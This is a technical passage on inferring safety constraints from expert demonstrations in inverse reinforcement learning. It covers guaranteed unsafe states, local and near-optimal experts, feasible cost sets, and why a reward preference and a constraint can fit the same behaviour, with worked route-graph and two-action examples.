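3. Jump to a random point within that range, record the trajectory and go back to step 2.

In the long run, this samples the lower-cost trajectories uniformly. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, these trajectories form an ellipsoid, so the ends of each range are the roots of a quadratic equation. For less regular systems, the method searches for a usable point along the line and needs more samples to cover the set.

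The method does not require equations for the dynamics. In the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues sample sequences of controls and run them through a simulator. Zhang and colleagues instead learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. They use it to generate trajectories near each demonstration that would earn more reward than the demonstration, and treat these as examples of what the constraint forbids, so no robot has to carry them out. The quality of this evidence depends on the model's accuracy. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a bend at high speed, the learner may conclude that a rule forbids the bend.

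A long trajectory is weak evidence even when it certainly breaks the constraint. If it passes through four cells that no demonstration visits, it rules out only the sets that leave all four open, which is one in sixteen. A trajectory with only one such cell rules out half of all sets. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary only one or a few points along it. This is valid when costs add up along the path, because lowering the cost of one stretch then lowers the total.

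They measured the benefit on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where the expert takes the shortest permitted path and may move diagonally. The grid is small enough to list all the better paths. At the start there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets.

| Demonstrations | Sets that pass the first test | Sets that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
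| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which gives the $2^8 = 256$ sets in the middle column. The second test shows that six of these cells must be forbidden and that at least one of the other two must be. Both of those two belong to the real obstacle, but no further demonstration can settle which of them is forbidden, because every path that beats a demonstration and uses one of them also passes through another cell that could be the forbidden one.

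### Guaranteed unsafe states

A state is guaranteed unsafe if every forbidden set consistent with the demonstrations contains it, and guaranteed safe if none does. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses these definitions and treats all the consistent constraints together as the learner's uncertainty. If the assumptions about the expert are right, the true forbidden set is one of the consistent ones, so it contains every guaranteed unsafe state.

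To check a cell, Chou and colleagues add the condition that it is allowed and use the solver to find out whether any consistent set remains. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. In the plain problem, a simpler test is to forbid every unvisited cell except the one in question. If some better trajectory is still open, that cell must be the only unvisited one on it. A cell is therefore guaranteed unsafe exactly when some better trajectory passes through it and otherwise uses only cells the expert has visited.

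No junction in the route graph meets this condition, because S–x–y–G and S–z–y–G each have two unvisited junctions. At least one state must be forbidden, but no state is in all ten sets, since {y} and {x, z} have no member in common. If another trip had shown that x is allowed, y would be guaranteed unsafe. Only the visited states are guaranteed safe, because the largest set always contains all the others.

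A planned path can avoid every guaranteed unsafe state and still be unacceptable. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) recommends planning through guaranteed safe states where possible. If the planner finds no such path, the paper suggests avoiding the guaranteed unsafe states, and calls a path that does so "not definitely unsafe". In the route graph, no state is guaranteed unsafe, so the planner could take S–x–y–G, even though all ten sets forbid that route. A list of guaranteed unsafe states does not record that at least one of x and y must be forbidden. A planner can keep this information by storing the conditions $o_x+o_y\ge1$ and $o_z+o_y\ge1$.

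### How much of an obstacle demonstrations can reveal

Suppose the forbidden set is a region of space, such as a pillar, and the agent moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that every guaranteed unsafe state lies within $\Delta x$ of the region's boundary, however many demonstrations there are.

The proof follows from the condition for a guaranteed unsafe state. If $u$ is guaranteed unsafe, some better trajectory passes through $u$ and otherwise uses only states known to be safe. The state just before $u$ is therefore outside the region and at most $\Delta x$ from $u$. The straight line from that state to $u$ must cross the region's boundary, so $u$ is within $\Delta x$ of the boundary.

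For a disc with a radius of 1 m and steps of 0.1 m, the guaranteed unsafe states must lie in a ring between 0.9 m and 1 m from the centre, which covers $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the disc's area. For a radius of 10 m and the same steps, the share is about 2%. These are upper limits, and the learner may be able to establish much less.

Not knowing what is in the middle is often harmless. The 2019 paper shows that any trajectory that starts and ends outside the region and enters it must have at least one state in this outer shell, because the agent cannot cross the shell in a single step. Forbidding the whole shell therefore keeps the agent out of the middle too. But a drone that can land in the middle, or a faster robot whose steps are long enough to cross the shell, would still need to know about the middle. A learner that knows the family of shapes, such as solid discs, may be able to fill in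 the middle.

In continuous time, the step length shrinks to zero, and so does the thickness of the shell. The states guaranteed to be unsafe can then lie only on the boundary, which has no area. A continuous path that enters the region passes through infinitely many of its points, so the learner cannot identify any particular interior point as unsafe.

In practice, Chou and colleagues record a continuous path only at certain moments and divide the space into grid cells, which lets them mark whole cells as unsafe. But the record may miss the violation. If a path clips a pillar between two recorded moments, and the only recorded cell that no demonstration visited is a harmless one nearby, the learner will mark that harmless cell as unsafe.

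They prove that this cannot happen if every cell is either entirely inside or entirely outside the obstacle and the record includes every cell that the path crosses. If the record can miss cells, the guarantee applies only to the obstacle padded by the greatest distance the system could travel during the longest sampled stretch. In their simulated car experiment, the car moves one unit per second and the longest trajectory took 14.1 seconds, so the padding is at least 14 units. They report much smaller errors in practice than the bound allows.

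### The cost function and the dynamics

The outer shell limits what can be learned, and the expert's cost function often limits it further. Most of the experiments by Chou and colleagues use path length as the cost. To show that a point just inside a long straight wall is forbidden, the learner needs a path that is shorter than the demonstration and enters the wall only at that point. The states before and after the point are on the same side of the wall, so moving the point onto the straight line between them gives an even shorter path that stays outside. The original path therefore cannot be shorter than an optimal demonstration, and the point is never guaranteed unsafe. Corners are different because cutting a corner shortens the path.

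This helps explain why, in their experiments, the guaranteed unsafe set was often much smaller than the obstacle. Changing the costs in the route graph has a similar effect. If the edge from S to x cost 4 instead of 1, S–x–y–G would cost 6 and no longer beat the demonstration. Only S–z–y–G would need blocking, so 12 sets would fit instead of 10. A demonstration reveals more about a forbidden place when the expert has a strong reason to go there.

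What the learner can infer also depends on the agent's dynamics. A stretch of a demonstration provides evidence only if the agent could have done something else between its two ends. A train on a single track has no alternative, so the learner can't infer anything from its route about the land beside the track. Agents that are easier to control can reach more of the shell and let the learner isolate individual states.

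### Experts that find only a local optimum

The second test assumes that the expert compared its trajectory with every alternative. But a person steering a robot arm may only have made small adjustments until no more of them helped. Such a trajectory is locally optimal, so the learner can conclude only that the constraint blocks better trajectories close to it.

The 2020 paper by Chou and colleagues expresses this through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a local optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy. If a small change to the trajectory would lower its cost, an active constraint has to block that change. The conditions give each constraint a multiplier, which can be positive only if the constraint is active. The learner looks for a constraint and multipliers that satisfy the conditions at every demonstration, and does not need to sample lower-cost trajectories.

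A state is globally learnable if some collection of globally optimal demonstrations and better trajectories would make it guaranteed unsafe, and locally learnable if some collection of locally optimal demonstrations would. Chou and colleagues prove that every locally learnable state is also globally learnable. A globally optimal trajectory must satisfy the KKT conditions and also be at least as good as every distant safe alternative, so fewer constraints are consistent with it. A state is guaranteed unsafe when all the consistent constraints forbid it, so having fewer of them can make more states guaranteed unsafe.

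Assuming local rather than global optimality can greatly reduce what the learner can infer. In one of their examples, two demonstrations bend round an obstacle that the learner knows is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the demonstrations are globally optimal, a substantial part of the box is guaranteed unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, no area is guaranteed unsafe, because a horizontal line of zero thickness that touches the middle of each path is enough to explain them. No small change can shorten a path that is pressed against the line.

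A similar thing happens in the route graph if the traveller only considers replacing one junction with another. It compares S–d–G with S–w–G, finds that w costs more, and stops. All 16 sets would fit that behaviour. A learner that wrongly assumed global optimality would conclude that something blocks y or both x and z, even though the traveller had never considered those routes.

The theorem compares what can be learned under each assumption when the learner has every better trajectory. When a system's dynamics are complicated, sampling finds only a few of these trajectories. In quadrotor experiments, the KKT method learned more than the sampling method, even though it makes a weaker assumption about the expert.

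### Experts that are nearly optimal

A similar correction applies when the expert is only close to the global optimum. Suppose its cost $c$ is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest permitted cost. The lowest permitted cost is then at least $c/(1+\delta)$, so the learner can be sure only that trajectories costing less than this are forbidden. The second test stays the same except for this lower threshold.

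With a demonstration that costs 5, the route graph gives:

| Largest possible excess cost $\delta$ | Routes that must be blocked | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | S–x–y–G and S–z–y–G | 10 |
| 25% to just below 66.7% | S–x–y–G | 12 |
| 66.7% or more | None | 16 |

At exactly 25%, the threshold is 4, so the traveller might have chosen a route costing 5 even if the one costing 4 was open. At 66.7%, the traveller might have chosen it even if the route costing 3 was also open, so the demonstration shows only that d is allowed.

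Discarding every trajectory above the threshold can leave little to learn from. Chou and colleagues instead assign each trajectory a probability of being forbidden. In a driving simulator, where people steered a car round an obstacle, they treated any path with a cost below $0.9c$ as certainly forbidden. Between $0.9c$ and $c$, the probability fell linearly from 1 to 0. The cell variables then take values between 0 and 1, giving a map of how likely each cell is to be forbidden. The recovered map had the largest error of all their experiments, as they had expected, because some paths will have the wrong label.

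The bound $\delta$ is an assumption, and the guarantees no longer hold if it is too small. The true forbidden set may then fail the second test, and a state that appears guaranteed unsafe may be safe. This happened to some extent in the 2019 paper, when people demonstrated a task for a robot arm in virtual reality. The paper used a threshold of $0.9c$ and at first overestimated the range of forbidden hand angles, partly because the bound was inaccurate. A fifth demonstration that used some of those angles removed most of the error.

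Sometimes no forbidden set can make all the demonstrations optimal. Suppose the traveller took S–d–G on Monday and S–x–y–G on Tuesday. Tuesday's trip is possible only if x and y are both allowed, but Monday's is optimal only if one of them is forbidden. Either the traveller was careless on Monday, or the learner has the wrong costs, or the rule changed overnight. The 2019 method still gets an answer by looking for a constraint that explains as many of the better trajectories as possible and ignoring the rest.

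No comparable threshold exists for experts that are only roughly locally optimal. The learner can allow small violations of the KKT conditions, but the 2020 paper notes that nobody knows in general how the size of a violation relates to the trajectory's excess cost. In its experiments, the recovered sets still tended to stay inside the true ones, but there is no proof that they must.

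## Which cost functions and budgets fit the same policy

A forbidden set only sorts states into allowed and forbidden. A budgeted constraint assigns a cost to every state-action pair and sets a budget, which allows more ambiguity. The delivery robot may cross the wet floor on half its trips because crossing has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.5, or because crossing has a cost of 40 and the budget is 20. The learner is still given the reward, and what it can infer about the cost again depends on whether the expert is noisy or perfect.

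### The optimality condition

Let $f(\mu)$ be the regulariser, the penalty in the expert's objective for acting too predictably. With entropy regularisation, $f$ is minus the entropy of the action choices, divided by $\beta$. The expert maximises $\sum \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) - f(\mu)$ over the occupancy measures that stay within the budgets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $\mu$ is optimal exactly when the reward has the form

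$$r(s,a) = \nabla f(\mu)(s,a) + \big(\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]\big) + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a) - g(s,a).$$

If the expert spends slightly more of its time on one state-action pair, it gains $r$ and loses $\nabla f$ per unit of time added, so $r-\nabla f$ is the marginal value of that pair. At the optimum, no permitted shift of time between pairs can raise the total, so two pairs can differ in marginal value only if the expert has no permitted way to profit from the difference.

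For entropy regularisation, $\nabla f$ is $\frac1\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. It is strongly negative for rare actions because taking a rare action slightly more often adds a lot of randomness. The shaping term adds the same total to every policy, so it does not change which policy is optimal for the expert.

The sum covers only the active constraints. Each has a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, the amount of reward that offsets one unit of its cost. An expert that has used up its budget cannot take a costly action more often without reducing cost elsewhere, so the costly action can keep a higher marginal value than the others.

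The last term, $g$, is never negative and is zero for every action the expert takes. It is needed because the frequency of an action cannot fall below zero, so lowering the reward of an action the expert never takes does not change the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, rewards of 0 and 2, no constraint, and half the squared length of $\mu$ as the regulariser. The expert always takes the second action, and would still do so if the first had a reward of −100. With entropy regularisation, $g$ is zero for every action because the expert takes every action some of the time.

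Their main example has the same two actions and rewards, but uses entropy regularisation with $\beta=1$ and caps the second action at 3/4 of all choices. Written as a budgeted constraint, the cap is the cost $[0,1]$ with a budget of 0.75. There is only one state, so the occupancy measure is the policy, and the budget limits the average cost per choice. The expert would take the second action 88% of the time without the cap, so the best policy under it is $[1/4, 3/4]$.

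Subtracting $\ln\pi$ from the reward gives $[1.39, 2.29]$. In a one-state problem, a shaping term is the same number for both actions, here 1.39. Subtracting it leaves $[0, 0.90]$, which is the cost $[0,1]$ times a multiplier of 0.90 (exactly $2-\ln 3$).

The multiplier also converts the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. If the expert had no cap but lost 0.90 of reward each time it took the second action, its rewards for the two actions would be $[0, 1.10]$. Since $e^{1.10}\approx 3$, it would take the second action about three times as often as the first, as it does under the cap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this equivalence for every strictly convex regulariser.

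A tighter cap needs a larger multiplier. At a cap of 0.01 the multiplier is 6.6. At a cap of zero no finite multiplier is large enough, because an entropy-regularised agent gives every action a nonzero probability, however large the penalty. For a noisy expert, the condition therefore covers budgeted constraints but not hard ones, where the cap is zero.

### Scale, shift and shaping

The cap in the two-action problem can be written in other ways. If the expert takes the second action with probability $p$, these constraints all limit $p$ to 0.75:

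| Cost of each action | Budget | Constraint on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.75 | $p \le 0.75$ |
| [0, 2] | 1.5 | $2p \le 1.5$ |
| [1, 2] | 1.75 | $1+p \le 1.75$ |

The second row changes only the unit. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that an agent may use at most 3 units of energy on average. If the units are kilowatt-hours, the same rule in megajoules has a budget of 10.8. The third row adds a fixed charge of 1 to every choice and raises the budget to match. The multiplier falls from 0.90 to 0.45 in the second row because the unit changes, but the fixed charge does not affect it.

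With several states, the fixed charge becomes a shaping term. For any positive number $k$ and any potential $\eta$, the constraint stays the same under

$$c'(s,a) = k\,c(s,a) + \eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')], \qquad b' = k\,b + \mathbb{E}[\eta(s_0)],$$

where $b$ limits the expected discounted sum of costs. The telescoping sum that protects optimal behaviour from reward shaping applies here too. Every policy's total cost changes by the same amount, and the budget changes with it.

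In the delivery robot example, the wet floor has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.9$. If we set the potential to 0.9 in the lobby and 1 at the loading bay, the costs of the three routes stay the same, but waiting at the bay now costs 0.1 per step. Over an endless wait this adds up to $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.9$, so the budget rises to 1.4. The new cost function and budget permit exactly the same policies as the old ones, although someone who read the new cost function might think the rule was partly about loitering at the bay.

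Suppose the agent can reach every state, and the constraint rules out some policies while leaving others strictly under budget. Then these are the only changes that keep the set of permitted policies the same. Requiring costs to be nonnegative excludes some potentials but still allows the charge for waiting.

Gaurav and colleagues deal with the choice of unit by fixing the budget in advance and learning only the cost. They argue that this loses nothing if the learned cost can take any value. It does not make the cost unique, because a constant can still be added to every action's cost if the costs are rescaled to compensate. With the budget fixed at 0.75, the costs $[0,1]$ and $[3/7, 6/7]$ both cap the second action at 0.75. The range of the learned cost also matters. If a learner fixed the budget at 1.5 and used as its cost the output of a classifier that never exceeds 1, the average cost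 per choice could never reach the budget, and the learned constraint would have no effect.

### What a noisy expert reveals about costs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state their condition for rewards. The following derivation solves it for the costs instead. With entropy regularisation $g$ is zero, so

$$r(s,a)-\tfrac1\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; \eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')] + \sum_{i\ \text{active}}\lambda_i\,c_i(s,a).$$

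The learner knows the reward and $\beta$, and it can work out the policy from an unlimited record of behaviour, so it can compute the left-hand side. If the result is a pure shaping term, the reward explains the behaviour without any constraint. Otherwise at least one constraint must be active.

Suppose there is exactly one constraint. Its cost is then the left-hand side minus an unknown shaping term, divided by an unknown positive multiplier, so the policy determines the cost up to scale and shaping. Once the learner picks a version of the cost, the budget must equal the expert's average cost, because the expert uses the whole budget. The learner could use the left-hand side as the cost. In the two-action problem, that cost is $[1.39, 2.29]$ and the expert's average cost is 2.06. A budget of 2.06 again caps the second action's probability at 0.75.

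This recipe works for any policy that gives every action some probability, so finding a constraint that fits is no evidence that the expert had one. Suppose the learner believes the rewards are $[0,2]$, and the expert takes the second action 60% of the time because it is distracted. The learner will infer a cap of 0.6 on the second action. If the expert instead takes the second action 95% of the time, which is more than the reward alone would produce, the learner will infer a cap of 0.05 on the first. However, some demonstrations fit no forbidden set.

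When several constraints are active, the policy determines only the weighted sum of their costs, again up to shaping. Take three actions with rewards $[0,2,2]$ and $\beta=1$. Without a constraint, the expert would take each of the last two actions 47% of the time. Capping each of their probabilities at 0.3 changes the policy to $[0.4, 0.3, 0.3]$. A single cap of 0.6 on their combined probability gives the same policy, because their rewards are equal and the expert splits the 0.6 evenly.

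Subtracting $\ln\pi$ and a constant from the rewards leaves $[0, 2.29, 2.29]$. This is 2.29 times the joint cost $[0,1,1]$. It is also 2.29 times $[0,1,0]$ plus 2.29 times $[0,0,1]$, the costs of the separate caps. Many other combinations give the same total, such as the costs $[0,2,1]$ and $[0,1,2]$, each with a budget of 0.9 and a multiplier of 0.76.

However long the record of this expert, the learner cannot tell which of these constraints it obeys. The constraints do differ, as a change of reward to $[0,3,1]$ makes clear:

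| Constraint | Policy with rewards [0, 2, 2] | Policy with rewards [0, 3, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Last two actions at most 0.3 each | [0.4, 0.3, 0.3] | [0.4, 0.3, 0.3] |
| Last two actions at most 0.6 together | [0.4, 0.3, 0.3] | [0.40, 0.53, 0.07] |
| Costs [0, 2, 1] and [0, 1, 2], at most 0.9 each | [0.4, 0.3, 0.3] | [0.43, 0.33, 0.23] |

Under the joint cap, the expert can take the second action more often by using the room left by the less attractive third action. Separate caps prevent this, so the policy stays the same while the multipliers change from 2.29 each to 3.29 and 1.29. If the separate caps are correct, a learner that chose the joint cap would allow the second action almost twice as often as it should.

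A constraint that is not active has no effect on the policy. In the two-action problem, a second constraint might limit the first action to half of all choices. The expert takes that action only a quarter of the time, so its policy is $[1/4, 3/4]$ with or without this constraint. The learner can rule out only budgets that the expert's policy would exceed, so any cost function could belong to a further constraint with a large enough budget. A constraint also has no effect if its budget equals the cost the expert would have incurred without it, because the multiplier is then zero.

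Noise let us tell whether the stairs were forbidden, but it would not help us detect a rule that limited them to one trip in five. With $\beta=1$ and the wet floor forbidden, the robot takes the stairs in 11.9% of runs, which is already below the 20% limit. The limit would therefore never affect the robot, and we could not detect it from any record of the robot's behaviour.

### The feasible cost set of a perfect expert

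Without regularisation, the learner can no longer infer the size of a cost from how often the expert takes an action. Yue and colleagues (2024) describe which costs fit by comparing each action with what the expert does. Let $A_r(s,a)$ be the extra reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the expert, compared with following the expert from the start. Let $A_c(s,a)$ be the corresponding extra cost. Adding a shaping term changes neither quantity, so both are the same for all constraints that differ only by shaping.

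Their feasible cost set contains the costs that satisfy these conditions in every state where the expert has a policy:

| Action | Condition on the extra cost | For a robot that always takes the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | $A_c = 0$ | Corridor |
| The expert avoids it, although $A_r > 0$ | $A_c > 0$ | Wet floor |
| The expert avoids it, and $A_r \le 0$ | $A_c \le 0$ | Stairs |

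The condition on the wet floor follows from the corridor being optimal. Crossing the wet floor would earn the robot 1 more than taking the corridor. If crossing also cost no more than the corridor, the robot could switch to it and stay within the budget, so the corridor would not be optimal. Yue and colleagues also prove that an expert that passes up a higher-reward action like this one must have used its whole budget. Otherwise it could use the remainder to take that action occasionally and earn more.

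They assume that the constraint is hard or, if the budget is positive, that the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in a given state. The condition that $A_c$ is zero for the expert's own actions depends on this assumption. When only the wet floor has a cost, of 1, and the budget is 0.5, the robot crosses it on half of all trips. Each crossing costs 0.5 more than the average and each trip through the corridor 0.5 less, so $A_c$ is not zero for either, and the set would exclude the true cost function. The assumption is strong for budgeted constraints, because mixing actions is often the only way to use up a budget exactly.

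A hard constraint has a budget of zero, so the expert incurs no cost anywhere it goes. The conditions then require only that the corridor and the stairs have zero cost and the wet floor has a positive cost. The size of that positive cost doesn't affect behaviour, because any positive cost exceeds the budget.

### Where the condition on the stairs comes from

The robot's behaviour can be optimal even if the stairs have an extra cost, because under a hard constraint the robot would avoid them anyway. The assumption about hard constraints and deterministic experts doesn't rule out an extra cost either, since it concerns only the budget and how the expert acts.

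The condition comes from the minimality requirement in the 2024 paper's definition, which admits only costs with as few violations as possible. Yue and colleagues count every state-action pair with $A_c>0$ as a violation, so an extra cost for the stairs would add a violation without explaining anything more. In their proof, they acknowledge that any cost for such an action leaves the expert optimal, then use the minimal set to justify the condition.

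*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the result with all its conditions, but defines a feasible cost as any cost that makes the expert optimal, without requiring the fewest violations. The result is false under that definition, because a hard constraint that forbids both the wet floor and the stairs makes the corridor optimal but does not meet the result's condition on the stairs.

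The same paper also studies inverse reward correction, which merges the multiplier and the cost into a single change $\Delta r$ to the reward. A correction is in the feasible set exactly when the expert's actions are optimal under $r+\Delta r$. If the corridor's reward stays at 4, the correction for the stairs can be anything from a bonus of 2 to an arbitrarily large penalty.

According to the 2024 paper's informal explanation, a different route with the same reward as the expert's must break the constraint. This does not follow, because a perfect optimiser could choose either of two permitted routes with equal rewards. The formal result treats ties like less rewarding actions. On a later conference poster, Yue and colleagues say that routes with equal or lower rewards may or may not break the constraint. Optimality alone supports only this conclusion, which is weaker than the condition in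 the table.

In two of Yue and colleagues' four grid worlds, the similarity between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below its maximum, even though the algorithms kept exploring. They explain that the minimal set left out the parts of the true constraint that did not influence the expert's behaviour. The learner correctly copied that behaviour while still treating some forbidden cells as allowed.

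### Combining two detours

For budgeted constraints, the conditions have another weakness because they apply to each action separately. Suppose the wet floor costs 0.6, the corridor 0.5 and the stairs nothing, with a budget of 0.5. The robot always takes the corridor, which uses the whole budget. The wet floor costs more than the corridor and the stairs cost less, so all the conditions hold.

Yet the corridor is not optimal. A robot that crosses the wet floor on five trips out of six and takes the stairs on the sixth has an average cost of $\frac56\times0.6=0.5$, which is within the budget. Its average reward is $\frac56\times5+\frac16\times2=4.5$, compared with 4 for the corridor. Taking the stairs on one trip lowers the average cost enough to allow the wet floor on the other five. The proof in the 2024 paper does not cover this case because it compares each tempting action with the expert's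 action and never combines two departures from the expert's policy.

The optimality condition of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives a way to repair the result. Set $f$ to zero and suppose that the expert visits every state and has used up its budget. It then follows that a cost makes the expert optimal exactly when a single multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

$$A_r(s,a) \;\le\; \lambda\,A_c(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

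The multiplier $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between reward and cost. Crossing the wet floor gains 1 in reward for an extra cost of 0.1, a rate of 10, so $\lambda$ must be at least 10. At the stairs, the robot would give up 2 in reward to save 0.5 in cost, a rate of 4, so $\lambda$ can be at most 4. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so the robot would do better by reducing its cost at the stairs and using the difference to cross the wet floor.

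Hard constraints do not have this problem. An expert that obeys a hard constraint has a cost of zero, and no action can cost less, so one detour cannot free up budget for another.

If the wet floor costs 0.75 or more, its rate is at most 4 and the corridor is optimal. With the other two costs and the budget held fixed, any such cost fits a perfect robot's behaviour equally well. We could recover the exact cost from a noisy robot with an active budget, because how often it takes each of the three routes shows how far apart their costs are, up to a common scale.

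## When reward and constraint are both unknown

Most constraint inference assumes a known reward. If the reward is unknown, the learner must also work out how much of the expert's behaviour comes from the reward and how much from the constraints. With budgeted constraints, a preference in the reward can produce exactly the same behaviour as a constraint.

### Turning a constraint into a penalty

Suppose a budget $b$ limits the expert's average cost $\sum\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. A Lagrangian moves this limit into the objective by charging the expert a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost and paying it the same price per unit of budget:

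$$L(\mu,\lambda) = \sum \mu(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)\big] - f(\mu) + \lambda b .$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ over all policies is an unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is equivalent to the constrained one under two conditions. First, some policy must stay strictly under budget. There is then a multiplier $\lambda^*$ at which the maximum of $L$ equals the best value the expert can achieve within the budget. The constrained optimum achieves this value and stays within the budget, so $L$ at this policy is at least as large, which means the policy maximises $L$. It is therefore also optimal for the reward $r-\lambda^*c$. Second, the regulariser $f$ must be strictly convex. The unconstrained problem then has only one optimum, which must be this policy.

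Without regularisation, only the first half of the argument works. Every constrained optimum is still optimal for the penalised reward, but other policies may be optimal too. In the paper's counterexample, a perfectly optimising expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, and may take the second at most 3/4 of the time. It takes the second action exactly 3/4 of the time, and the multiplier is 1. Both penalised rewards are then 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the second action and breaks the limit. No penalty makes 3/4 the only optimal choice, because the expert would always take the second action under a smaller penalty and never take it under a larger one.

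A hard constraint leaves no policy strictly under budget, so the first condition fails. In practice, a penalty can still be hard to tell from a ban. Any penalty above 1 on the wet floor makes a perfect delivery robot take the corridor every time, as a ban would. A noisy robot with $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 10 would cross the wet floor on only about one trip in 9,200.

### Rival explanations of one policy

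In the two-action problem with entropy regularisation and $\beta=1$, an expert takes the second action 75% of the time. All of these explanations predict exactly that:

| Rewards | Limit on the second action | Multiplier | Share of the second action without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1.10] | None | – | 75% |
| [0, 2] | 3/4 | 0.90 | 88% |
| [0, 5] | 3/4 | 3.90 | 99% |

Subtracting the multiplier from the second reward gives 1.10 in each of the last two rows, so the penalised rewards are the same as those of the unconstrained expert. A longer record of the same expert would not help us tell the explanations apart, because their predictions differ only about what the expert would do if someone removed the limit.

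If the learner does not know which action the limit applies to, it cannot even tell from the record which action the expert prefers. An expert with rewards of [0, −2] would take the second action 12% of the time without a limit. If a rule limits it to taking the first action at most a quarter of the time, it takes the second action 75% of the time, as the other experts do.

Any reward function can explain a noisy expert if the learner is free to choose the constraint, because the method for inferring a cost from a known reward works for any reward. Any reward can also explain a perfect expert that always takes the same action in each state, because a hard constraint that forbids every other action makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

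### What an active constraint hides about the reward

The problem is smaller when the learner knows the constraint and wants to infer the reward, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting. Their optimality condition shows that, for a noisy expert, active constraints add a cone of further rewards to the potential-shaping class. The cone consists of all nonnegative weighted sums of those constraints' costs.

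In the two-action problem, only the gap between the two rewards matters. If the expert takes the second action 75% of the time and there is no limit, the gap must be 1.10. If the limit is 75%, the gap can be 1.10 or more, because an expert with a stronger preference would also be held to 75%. The set of reward pairs that explain the behaviour therefore grows from a line to a half-plane.

If the true rewards were [0, 1], the expert would take the second action 73% of the time. This is below the limit, so we could infer from the record that the gap between the rewards is exactly 1. A limit that the expert does not reach makes the reward no harder to infer.

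A learner that doesn't model the limit makes a worse mistake by inferring a gap of exactly 1.10, which excludes the true rewards of [0, 2]. More data only increases its confidence in that gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that unconstrained IRL can exclude the true reward whenever a constraint is active.

They add that unconstrained IRL can copy a constrained expert only if the rewards it can choose from include the penalty. They tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with limits on how often the expert could visit two regions. The learner had the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. Given the constraints, constrained IRL reproduced the occupancy measure with a total error below 0.000002. Unconstrained IRL had an error of 0.095 when it could assign rewards only to the 20 boundary cells, and 0.009 when it could assign them to every cell.

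### The known-reward assumption

Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Knowing the reward stops the learner from explaining every constraint as a preference, but it does not guarantee identifiability. Ten forbidden sets fit the route graph even when the travel costs are known. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore claim too much in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they say that ICRL algorithms generally assume a known reward to guarantee identifiability.

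Many methods for learning constraints work only if the reward or task cost is known. Chou and colleagues need each task's cost function to find the lower-cost trajectories that the expert avoided. Kim and colleagues learn constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert avoided, so they need a way to tell which behaviour is highly rewarding. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still treats rewards as observable, although it treats costs as unobservable.

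In simulated tests, the environment supplies the reward. The 2022 benchmark uses artificial experts trained on chosen rewards and constraints, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, and without them a method's answers can't be checked. Nobody knows the drivers' exact rewards either. Such a test can show that a method works with the right reward, but not how well it works with a wrong one.

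Outside a simulator, an engineer could write the reward by hand. This is reasonable for a delivery robot programmed to save time, but harder for people, who may also care about comfort or the view. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list driving and human–robot interaction among the cases where rewards are unknown and hard to design.

Learning the reward from the same demonstrations does not help identify the constraint. In the two-action problem, ordinary IRL would return rewards of [0, 1.10], which fully explain the behaviour without a constraint. Demonstrations from an expert with the same reward but no constraint would resolve this ambiguity, but for a safety rule, collecting them would mean recording people who are free to break it.

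### When the reward is slightly wrong

The learner works out a noisy expert's penalty from the reward by subtraction, so any error in the reward goes straight into the penalty. Suppose the true rewards are [0, 2] and the limit on the second action is 3/4. The learner's conclusion depends on what it believes the second reward to be:

| Believed second reward | Inferred constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
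| 2 | Second action at most 3/4 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | Second action at most 3/4 | 0.40 |
| 1.10 | None | – |
| 1 | First action at most 1/4 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.5 is harmless here because it changes only the multiplier. An error of 1 makes the learner restrict the wrong action. The learner can still recover a constraint with a large multiplier despite a sizeable error in the reward, but it may miss a constraint with a small multiplier or infer the opposite one. A reward error can also make the learner infer a constraint that doesn't exist. If the true rewards were [0, 1.10] with no limit and the learner believed they were [0, 1.2], it would infer a limit of 3/4.

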